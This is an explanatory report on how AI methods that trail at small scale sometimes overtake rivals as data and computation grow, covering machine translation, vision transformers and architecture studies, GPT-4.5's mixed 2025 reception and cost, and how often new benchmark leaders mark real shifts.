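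Banko and Brill (2001), two researchers at Microsoft, wanted a better grammar checker. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* describes how they considered designing new algorithms but first tried giving existing ones more text. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than." It needs no hand labelling, because any well-edited text already contains the right answers. They trained four simple learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. Each tenfold increase in text raised accuracy by a roughly constant amount. The field usually compared methods after a million words or less, when none of the four was close to its best accuracy.

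The clearest reversal in Banko and Brill's results concerns voting, in which a program combines the judgments of several methods. On very small collections of text, voting beat the best single method. Beyond a million words it added little, and on the largest collections it lowered accuracy. Voting helps when methods make different mistakes, and more text made their mistakes more alike. In a comparison of two of the methods, when one was wrong, the other was right 26 per cent of the time after a million words and 16 per cent after a billion. Banko and Brill concluded that researchers should put less effort into comparing methods trained only on small collections.

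Machine translation offers a measured example of one method overtaking another as training data grows. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) compared a neural translator with an older phrase-based one, which builds translations from short phrases it has seen before. They trained both on English text paired with Spanish, starting with 1/1024 of their collection and doubling it until they reached the full 386 million words. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

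With the smallest amount of training text, the phrase-based system scored 16.4 and the neural one 1.6. Given a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election, the neural system instead produced fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. The neural system caught up at about 15 million words. It led 25.7 to 24.7 at 24 million words and 31.1 to 28.4 with all the text.

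In the same experiment, the early slope was a poor guide to later gains. The neural system gained about 4 points per doubling over the first six doublings, but only about 1.35 over the last four. Extending the early slope would have given a final score of nearly 42, but the actual score was 31.1. The crossing also applied only to text similar to the training text. When Koehn and Knowles trained both systems on medical documents and tested them on legal ones, the phrase-based system scored 10.2 and the neural system 3.9. By 2017, neural systems had won public contests and Google had adopted one, so this experiment explained a reversal that had already happened.

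Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, found a similar crossing in image recognition. Convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet, have assumptions about images built into every layer, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer has far fewer such assumptions. It cuts an image into small squares, treats them like the words of a sentence, and has to learn from data how they relate.

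The Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. The researchers then trained both kinds on random subsets of a private Google collection of about 300 million images. A small Vision Transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of about the same speed with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal.

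The largest Vision Transformer eventually scored 88.55 per cent on ImageNet, just above the previous record of 88.5. Its pre-training took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips, about a fifth of what the previous record holder had used, which a leaderboard of accuracy scores would not show. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that other training choices could account for some of the difference in computation. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the computation to reach the same average accuracy.

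The built-in assumptions plausibly explain the crossing. They spare a network from learning certain facts about images, which helps a lot when data is scarce. With enough data, the network can learn those facts anyway, and perhaps something better. Hybrids that put a convolutional network in front of a Vision Transformer fit this explanation, since they had a slight advantage at small compute budgets that disappeared in larger models.

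Gwern suggests a related mechanism for language models. Memorising individual sums is the quickest way to get some of them right, but the list of memorised sums grows with the data, while a procedure for addition stays the same size. After enough examples, the procedure is the more compact solution. This is speculation, but if it is right, a network could appear to memorise poorly for a long time before it started to do arithmetic.

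### Ten designs at five sizes

The examples so far compare one newcomer with one established method. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 language models, using ten designs and sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on standard tests. The table shows SuperGLUE scores for six of the designs. For the plain Transformer, "tiny" means 16 million parameters and "XL" means 2.9 billion.

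| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Mixture of Softmaxes | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| GLU-Transformer | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Funnel Transformer | 49.4 | 58.5 | 62.9 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 51.3 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |

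The plain Transformer doesn't come first at any size, but when Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's test scores against computation, it had the steepest slope, at 0.28. The GLU-Transformer was next at 0.24. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search for better designs, led the plain Transformer by less than a point at the two smallest sizes and trailed it by three points at the largest. The small leads could easily be chance, but the three-point deficit is harder to dismiss.

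*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies the same kind of test to the history of the field. It compares a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without key improvements made after 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced in language work. The LSTM's slope seems to differ significantly from the Transformers', while the post-2017 improvements barely affect the slope. If that holds up, the move to Transformers changed how much a model gained from extra computation, while later refinements mostly gave a fixed advantage, a difference that leaderboard scores alone would not show.

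### Do small runs predict large ones?

AI developers regularly have to predict from small models which candidate will be best at full size, because they can't afford to train them all at that size. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, tested such predictions by training 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of collections, it checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. Rankings at 150 million parameters were right for about 80 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

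Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results at several sizes and extrapolating. None gave better decisions for the same computation than choosing the recipe that scored best at a single size. This is a problem for the view that slopes matter more than rank. In principle, a fitted curve can predict that one recipe will overtake another, which a ranking at one size can't. But noise makes the slopes hard to estimate. The curves crossed frequently, and the researchers found it difficult to tell real crossings from chance. Even at the largest size, repeated runs of the same recipe could have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

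This may not hold for bigger changes. All 1,050 models had the same basic design and differed in their training text, which may have kept their slopes close together. Going from 150 million parameters to a billion, with training text growing in proportion, also increases computation only about 44-fold, while Koehn and Knowles increased their training text a thousandfold.

Other recent results on the choice of training text also support relying on rank. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, found that changing the training data generally affects the predictions of small and large models in similar ways. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used models with 1 million parameters to predict how text mixtures would rank at 1 billion, and reports a rank correlation of 0.975 with the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the test at the larger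 size covered only 64 mixtures.

Other choices carry over less well to larger models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss when a limited set of text was repeated 36 times rather than 24. With 80 million parameters, 24 was better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. The best of the newer ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice, on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

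Researchers can also find it hard to agree on whether a crossing has happened. GPT-3 and most other language models predict text from left to right, whereas a diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares the two when text is scarce and models have to train on it repeatedly. The left-to-right models lead at first, but the diffusion models overtake them as computation increases. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the same crossing in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. It came later with more or better text, and earlier with larger models. In one comparison, a diffusion model trained on the equivalent of 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python code overtook a left-to-right model with matched settings.

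*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of diffusion models' advantage to dropping words at random during training, which a left-to-right model can do too. With this and similar safeguards against memorising, left-to-right models matched or beat diffusion models. Ni and colleagues, however, found that adding noise helped left-to-right models but did not close the gap. It is still unclear whether the crossing happened because of diffusion itself or because nobody had tuned left-to-right models for scarce text.

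### Generalists, and abilities no test asks for

A model can also trail because it does many jobs. Its limited parameters and training must serve all of them, while a specialized model's can all be used for a single test. GPT-3 was in this position when compared with fine-tuned models.

Koehn and Knowles measured this trade-off in another experiment, on translation from German to English. They trained separate neural systems on legal, medical and software text, the Koran, and film subtitles, plus one on everything together. The generalist scored 35.3 on software text, far below the software specialist's 42.1, and it also lost narrowly on law. Someone who saw only those two results would have had no reason to choose it. But it beat the specialists on the other three subjects and averaged 31 across all five. The law specialist averaged 10, because it was nearly useless outside law. The generalist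 may have won on some subjects because it had more text to learn from in total, so training one system on many subjects doesn't always lower its score on each.

A model may also have a new ability that no existing test measures. If a program that does sums also learned to write letters, its score on a test of sums would stay the same. Benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that they already expect machines to attempt and whose answers are easy to mark. Gwern thought a better test of GPT-3's flexibility might resemble François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (the original version of ARC-AGI), a set of image puzzles.

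A test may not detect an ability it covers while that ability is weak. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that models score above chance on some benchmarks only after very large training runs. Magnusson and colleagues' small models failed two programming tests so consistently that the scores couldn't separate good training text from bad. When the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the correct program, the small models predicted the ranking of the large ones about 80 per cent of the time. The same change didn't help with two mathematics tests.

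Anyone with a disappointing model can claim that the tests missed one of its abilities. The claim deserves attention only if they can name the ability and demonstrate it to others.

### Accepting a method and pursuing it

Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) discusses a similar problem in science, and distinguishes between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To accept a theory is to rely on it as if it were true, and Laudan thought scientists should accept the one that has solved the most important problems so far. To pursue a theory is to work on developing it, and he thought it was reasonable to pursue whichever one was making progress fastest, even if it had achieved less overall. Galileo's physics, for example, at first explained much less than Aristotle's, but it was quickly making sense of things that had long troubled Aristotle's followers, so a scientist could sensibly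 work on it while still relying on Aristotle's.

The translation results fit this well. In 2017, somebody with only a million words of parallel text should have used a phrase-based system, but a student choosing a research topic still had good reasons to work on neural ones. A leaderboard helps people choose which system to use now, but funders and researchers make mistakes when they use it to choose which research to pursue.

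But Laudan's rate of progress is measured over time, so it differs somewhat from the slope of a scaling curve. It depends partly on how many people work on an approach and how much money they have, so a popular method may advance quickly because it is popular. A scaling curve avoids that problem by keeping the method fixed and varying the computation, but it can't show what new ideas might add. Both measures also tend to favor new methods, because the easiest gains usually come first. And pursuing an approach can mean anything from one student's project to a billion-dollar training run, and weak evidence of a steep slope may be enough to justify the student's project.

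### Methods that never catch up

The curves in the invented example never flatten, but real ones often do. Suppose B's error can't fall below 15 per cent and follows 0.15 + 0.45 × *C*<sup>−0.24</sup>. At every size up to *C* = 100, this differs from B's original curve by less than two percentage points, so it would be hard to tell the two curves apart from a few noisy runs. But this version of B never overtakes A. It gets to within a point of A at around *C* = 40,000 and then falls further behind.

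Steady improvement can also reverse as training data grows. In one experiment, Banko and Brill had a program label new text and then learn from its own labels. Its accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 95.2 per cent with 10 million words of this text to 95.9 per cent with 100 million, then fell to 76.0 per cent with 500 million. A model can also improve after seeming to stall. In Tay and colleagues' results, the GLU-Transformer's SuperGLUE score went from 74.5 at the base size to 74.3 at the large size, which might have suggested that it had reached its limit. The XL version scored 82.9, the highest in the table.

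Even a real crossing may be too expensive to reach. If a run at *C* = 100 costs $100,000 and the price is proportional to computation, a run at 1,024 costs about $1 million and a run at one million costs $1 billion. Data can also run out, since many languages don't have 15 million words of translated text. Researchers will also be trying to improve the leading method, so the new method may have to overtake a better curve.

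The famous crossings are also a biased sample. People remember the Vision Transformer and neural translation because they won, and few write histories of the methods that never caught up. Tay and colleagues' results allow a rough count. Seven of the designs they tested scored below the plain Transformer on SuperGLUE at their smallest size, and all seven were further behind at their largest. The Funnel Transformer's deficit grew from 7.5 points to 13.5, and that of lightweight convolutions from 5.6 to 17.4. Designs of the same nominal size didn't always use the same computation, and these were published designs that somebody had thought promising, so the count isn't a precise estimate of how often a trailing method wins, but it helps correct the bias in the success stories.

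Tay and colleagues advise caution about using a design drastically different from the standard one for an expensive run. That seems right as a default, because if all we know about a method is that it is behind, we should expect it to stay behind. The case for the method is much stronger if it has been gaining on a well-tuned rival across several model sizes, preferably over at least a hundredfold range of computation. Outsiders can check this only if the developers publish results for smaller models trained in the same way, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

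## What did GPT-4.5's middling scores mean in 2025?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, two years after GPT-4. It did not come with a series of smaller models like the one that let readers of the GPT-3 paper see how performance changed with size. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it "our largest and best model for chat yet."

The public had already seen the system card, a document mostly about safety tests. In it, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model" and that it scored below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the company's tests for dangerous abilities. o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through many intermediate steps before they answer, and deep research is a tool that uses such a model to search the web. A frontier model is one at the leading edge of what AI can do, so this was an odd description of OpenAI's biggest model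 yet. The company deleted the line within hours, for reasons that were unclear, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also tried to lower expectations, warning that the model "won't crush benchmarks" and saying it had a different kind of intelligence.

### Ahead on facts, behind on mathematics

OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 only with its own models. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rival model released earlier the same week, the table uses results from Paul Gauthier's Aider coding test, as reported in Willison (2025), *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. All scores are percentages, and a dash means these sources give no score for that model on that test.

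| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 62.5 | 38.2 | 47 | 15 | – |
| PersonQA | Facts about people | 78 | 28 | 55 | – | – |
| MMMLU | Exam questions in many languages | 85.1 | 81.5 | – | 81.1 | – |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 71.4 | 53.6 | – | 79.7 | – |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 36.7 | 9.3 | – | 87.3 | – |
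| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 38.0 | 30.7 | – | 61.0 | – |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 32.6 | 23.3 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Aider polyglot | Programming in several languages | 45 | 23.1 | – | 60.4 | 60 (65 with reasoning) |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's existing general model, on every row of the table. It had the highest scores for factual knowledge, but o3-mini, a much smaller model, was far ahead in competition mathematics. In the rows from MMMLU to SWE-Lancer, OpenAI ran o3-mini at its high-effort setting, which lets it do more reasoning on each problem.

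GPT-4.5 and o3-mini each did better on one of the two software tests in OpenAI's announcement. o3-mini led by 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-4.5 solved three times as large a share of the SWE-Lancer jobs. The jobs it completed were worth $186,125, compared with $89,625 for o3-mini. GPT-4.5 was also well behind on Aider, but its SWE-Lancer result makes "worse at coding" too simple a summary.

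OpenAI also said that GPT-4.5 would hallucinate less, or make up fewer facts. On SimpleQA it gave wrong answers 37.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 44 per cent for o1. GPT-4.5 gave right answers 62.5 per cent of the time, so if both figures are shares of all the questions, it almost never declined to answer. It made fewer mistakes because it knew more, and seems to have been no better at recognising what it didn't know. PersonQA fits this explanation, because o1 got far fewer answers right there than GPT-4.5 but had almost the same hallucination rate, 20 per cent compared with 19.

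METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. It estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning that the model could complete tasks of about that length half the time. In METR's quick tests, the model performed between GPT-4o and o1, though the tests used software designed to get the best performance from o1.

### Thirty times the price

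GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o and $15 and $60 for o1. When Willison asked GPT-4.5 to summarise a long online discussion about its release, the answer took 154 seconds and cost just over $2. The same number of tokens would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that the original GPT-4 had also been expensive, at $30 and $60, or twice that for the version that could read longer texts. He expected that GPT-4.5, like GPT-4, would become cheaper as better chips arrived.

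OpenAI didn't publish the model's size. The usual estimate is that its pre-training used ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI but had early access to the model, gave that figure. Lambert reached it by guessing that the model had five times the parameters and twice the data. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one was large enough. This is the closest to first-hand confirmation, though Tootoonchian was describing a goal, not a measured result. The system card also has a tenfold figure, but it refers to an improvement in "computational efficiency," not to the amount of computation used.

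The baseline is also an estimate. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters used for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. According to unofficial reports, GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters per token and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ten times that would put GPT-4.5 at around 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

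### Better in ways that were hard to point to

After using GPT-4.5 for a few days, Karpathy concluded that "everything is a little bit better," but he found the improvements hard to demonstrate. He remembered having the same trouble two years earlier, at a hackathon where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. But the blogger tmychow recalls in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4 easily beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, and that at its launch it turned a hand-drawn sketch into a working website.

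Karpathy also ran a public poll in which people compared answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts. GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. OpenAI's own testers had preferred GPT-4.5, but only between 56.8 and 63.2 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of request. These results don't necessarily conflict, because if GPT-4.5 gave the more popular answer to 57 per cent of all prompts, it would still lose at least four rounds out of five about one time in nine. Five prompts are too few to show that GPT-4o was the better writer, but the poll does make it hard to believe that GPT-4.5 was better by a margin that anyone would notice.

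OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5's emotional intelligence more than any other quality. In one of its examples, a user says they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 replies with a few sympathetic sentences and asks whether they want to talk or be distracted, while another model gives a numbered list of six pieces of advice. The example is a nice one, but OpenAI could choose which examples to show, and this kind of tact may owe more to later training than to size. OpenAI said it had also developed new techniques for that training.

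### Had larger pre-training stopped paying?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of language models, called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger." Many people thought the model showed that making models larger no longer improved them enough to justify the cost. Two former OpenAI employees gave this view some support when they told Kahn that the company had intended the model, known internally as Orion, to be GPT-5, but that it never improved enough across the board.

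This claim could mean that the scaling trend had broken, so that ten times the computation now achieved less than it used to, or that the trend had held but the same money would achieve more if spent elsewhere. The evidence for these two versions differs a lot.

tmychow tested whether the trend had broken. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because they came out so close together, he assumed that they differed mainly in pre-training computation, fitted a curve of benchmark scores against it, and read off what a model with GPT-4.5's estimated computation should score. GPT-4.5 came out on the curve or above it.

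This is decent evidence against a sudden breakdown, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. GPT-4.5 came from another company and had newer post-training (everything developers do to a model after pre-training), which could have raised its scores. A commenter on the post made a similar point, adding that post-training may also have become more focused on the benchmarks themselves. The accuracy of GPT-4.5's position on the horizontal axis also depends on the estimate of its computation.

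A model can stay on the trend and still disappoint, because on that trend each tenfold increase in computation brings a fairly small improvement. If the exponent *b* in the power law for a model's loss is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the loss by 11 per cent and a hundred times cuts it by 21 per cent. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual increase in computation between whole-numbered GPT models at about a hundredfold. Anyone who expected GPT-4.5 to repeat the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was therefore expecting a tenfold increase in computation to bring the improvement that usually comes with a hundredfold increase.

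Users had also already seen part of the improvement over GPT-4, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, several versions of GPT-4o and its first reasoning models before GPT-4.5. tmychow thinks this was the main reason for the disappointment, since people compared GPT-4.5 with models that had two years of other improvements and never saw the effect of the extra pre-training by itself.

The case that OpenAI could have spent the money better is much stronger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training computation by roughly a factor of ten without losing performance. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, with $2 million on post-training in both cases, and get the same performance. Epoch AI acknowledges that the factor is rough and varies by benchmark.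 Even a factor of three would have made another very large pre-training run hard to justify in early 2025, at least for tasks like mathematics and programming.

Other large models had this problem too. xAI's Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but reviewers didn't find it much better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI makes a similar observation about Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. These cases make it less likely that OpenAI simply botched one training run.

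### Rivals that had learned to reason

Another explanation for GPT-4.5's scores is that comparing it with o3-mini was unfair, because the two models differed in how they were trained as well as in size. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then OpenAI found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to produce long chains of reasoning, and that using more computation for this improved results considerably. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and GPT-4.5 trailed most in those subjects.

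The scores in the table mostly fit this explanation. GPT-4.5 was four times as accurate as GPT-4o on the AIME problems, though neither had reasoning training. o3-mini, which did, scored 87.3 on AIME but only 15 per cent on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. Reasoning training had done little to replace the knowledge that a large model picks up from text.

But reasoning at length isn't the whole explanation, because models also beat GPT-4.5 without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning users can switch off, scored 65 per cent on Aider with reasoning and 60 without, so it kept three-quarters of its 20-point lead over GPT-4.5. DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model from a Chinese company, scored 48. Switching off Claude's reasoning isn't a perfectly clean test, because the training that taught it to reason may also have improved its immediate answers. Still, Anthropic told Lambert that Claude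 3.7 Sonnet had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Good data and post-training for programming seem to have mattered more than size.

Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than an older Claude model and regarded this as "a big disaster." OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

Whether the comparison was unfair depends on its purpose. It was fair for a customer choosing a model, because o1 could write two and a half times as many tokens as GPT-4.5 for the same money, enough for a fair amount of reasoning. A researcher who wanted to know whether larger pre-training still helped would have learned more from giving GPT-4.5 and a smaller model the same reasoning training. OpenAI expected scaling pre-training and scaling reasoning to complement each other, and wrote that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation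 for reasoning. Lambert cites results from DeepSeek and others which suggest that reinforcement learning works better on bigger models. If so, GPT-4.5's scores understated the value of its pre-training, but we can't tell by how much because OpenAI sold it without reasoning training.

Epoch AI suggests why OpenAI didn't add this kind of post-training to GPT-4.5. It takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial costs more and takes longer on a larger model. It also needs good practice problems, which take time to write. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and could improve a smaller model sooner.

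### The case that it was early

Lambert thought GPT-4.5 was "oddly, ahead of its time." He disagreed with the deleted line in the system card and considered GPT-4.5 a frontier model, though not an exciting release. He argued that OpenAI had pushed pre-training further than its computers could cheaply support, and that the model's real effect would come when developers combined it with reasoning and other advances. He predicted that within as little as a year, most of the models people used would be both fast and as large as GPT-4.5.

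Lambert's argument relies partly on claims about what OpenAI was doing in private. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, so an expensive model that few people use directly can still improve cheaper ones. Lambert wrote that OpenAI had been using GPT-4.5 to help train other models. He thought the latest GPT-4o was probably one of them, which would help explain why voters liked its writing, and that a future reasoning model might be another. He cited no document or named source for any of this, so even the claims he didn't word as guesses are best read as guesses.

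OpenAI's announcement and system card for GPT-4.5 both mention new techniques for training larger models with "data derived from smaller models," which is the reverse of distilling a large model into smaller ones. OpenAI could still have distilled GPT-4.5 later, which would have been sensible, but these statements are not evidence that it did.

Lambert also inferred that GPT-4.5 had finished training long before its release, because its knowledge stopped in 2023. Willison gives the cutoff as October 2023, the same as GPT-4o's. The shared date may only mean that OpenAI used some of the same data for both models, so it is weak evidence of when GPT-4.5's training ended.

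### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI had warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API. About a month and a half later, as tmychow recounts, it announced that it would withdraw the model, so the steady price decline Lambert expected never had time to happen. The withdrawal suggests that too few customers thought the model was worth 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence about pre-training itself, because OpenAI was short of chips. Altman had delayed the release to most ChatGPT subscribers because of the shortage, and the company said it had to weigh serving GPT-4.5 against building future models.

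GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, making it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. This counts against Lambert's timetable and supports the view that pre-training was a poor use of additional money in 2025. However, Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop once its experiments are included. It is also unclear whether to count the computation of any larger model OpenAI may have used to write training data for GPT-5.

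A shortage of chips can explain part of the retreat. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as powerful, so a run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would need over 800,000 of them for the same period. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, and it needed many of those to serve its users. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns," meaning that each tenfold increase in computation brings roughly the same gain. Reasoning was still improving faster than that, but he expected it to slow down, which would make pre-training worth the money again.

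Epoch AI agreed that the pause would be temporary. In September 2025, it expected post-training to become too expensive to keep growing at the same rate for much more than a year, and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI did return to pre-training new models. It released GPT-5.5, codenamed "Spud," on 23 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). This was its first fully retrained base model in the fourteen months since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. A base model is what pre-training produces, before any further training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Spud was "a new pretrain" that drew on about two years of research, and that he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the computing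 infrastructure for big training runs. He also mentioned "big model smell," a popular phrase for a hard-to-measure quality people notice in very large models. But he didn't say that Spud was larger than GPT-4.5, and a new base model could improve through better data or methods at the same size.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, was still arguing in June 2026 that pre-training wasn't dead, according to the episode description of Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026). Both executives were talking about their own company's strategy, so their optimism is weak evidence. The decision to train a new base model is stronger evidence because it cost real money. It shows that OpenAI hadn't given up on pre-training, but not that GPT-4.5 helped to train the models in between or was the right size.

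### How this differed from GPT-3

People who like GPT-4.5 can reasonably point out that GPT-3 also trailed on most benchmarks and that many critics misjudged it. But GPT-3 had an advantage in breadth that GPT-4.5 lacked. Most records in 2020 belonged to models that were each fine-tuned for a single task, while GPT-3 could attempt all the tasks. GPT-4.5's rivals were also general models, and people could use them in the same way, usually for much less money, although GPT-4.5 had better knowledge of facts.

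The methods behind the records also had very different prospects in 2020 and 2025. General models would largely replace the fine-tuned specialists that held records in 2020, while many of the 2025 records belonged to reasoning models, a recent development that was still improving quickly. Someone who judged methods by their scores would have underrated GPT-3, but in 2025 would have been right to expect large gains from reasoning training over the next year. They would have been wrong only if they concluded that it made pre-training unnecessary, since every reasoning model starts as a pre-trained one.

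GPT-3 also gave its supporters definite abilities to show sceptics, such as few-shot learning and three-digit addition. With GPT-4.5, Karpathy struggled to find clear examples of what had improved, and most voters in his poll preferred the older model's answers. Its best results were large gains in knowledge, which earlier models already had to a lesser degree. An ability that appears only when such a model also learns to reason would be a good reason to change this judgment, but GPT-4.5 as OpenAI released it could not have shown one.

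## How often does a new record signal a major shift?

Records are common, and most of the models that set them do not mark a major shift. Readers who distrust low scores because of GPT-3 therefore have reason to question high scores too.

### Seventeen leaders in 28 months

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has counted how often the top model changed. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026. These 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them, o1's, lasted 98 days.

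Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. It reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is only about two points every seven weeks. The uncertainty in a single model's score is much larger. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the confidence interval runs from 158 to 169.

Fable 5 also shows that a record can disappear without any change to the models involved. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it had taken first place on the index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI refits all the scores when it adds models or benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the count of leaders on 8 July, and in the table published with that count, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.29 to 161.00.

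The leader also depends on which index or test is used. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index of Artificial Analysis, another organisation that tests models, with 61 points to Fable 5's 60. On Epoch AI's index it scored 159, two points below Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of both, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Gemini 4 Carbon still led on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, by 53.9 per cent to 51.4.

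Those 28 months contain one strong candidate for a major shift, the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. One of those first models, o1-mini, took the lead on release. If it is the only one of the 17 leaders that introduced a major shift, then about 6 per cent of leaders did so. Someone who thinks more has changed since 2024 might count two or three.

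Steady progress produces records whether or not anything fundamental has changed. If scores on a benchmark climb from 20 to 90 per cent, models must set a series of records along the way, even if they all use the same method. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Developers then adopt a harder test, and a new series of records begins.

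### What a record does to the odds

When records are common, a new one can be weak evidence of a major shift. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 new models (5 per cent) mark a major shift. Of those 50, 80 per cent set a record, as do 50 per cent of the other 950.

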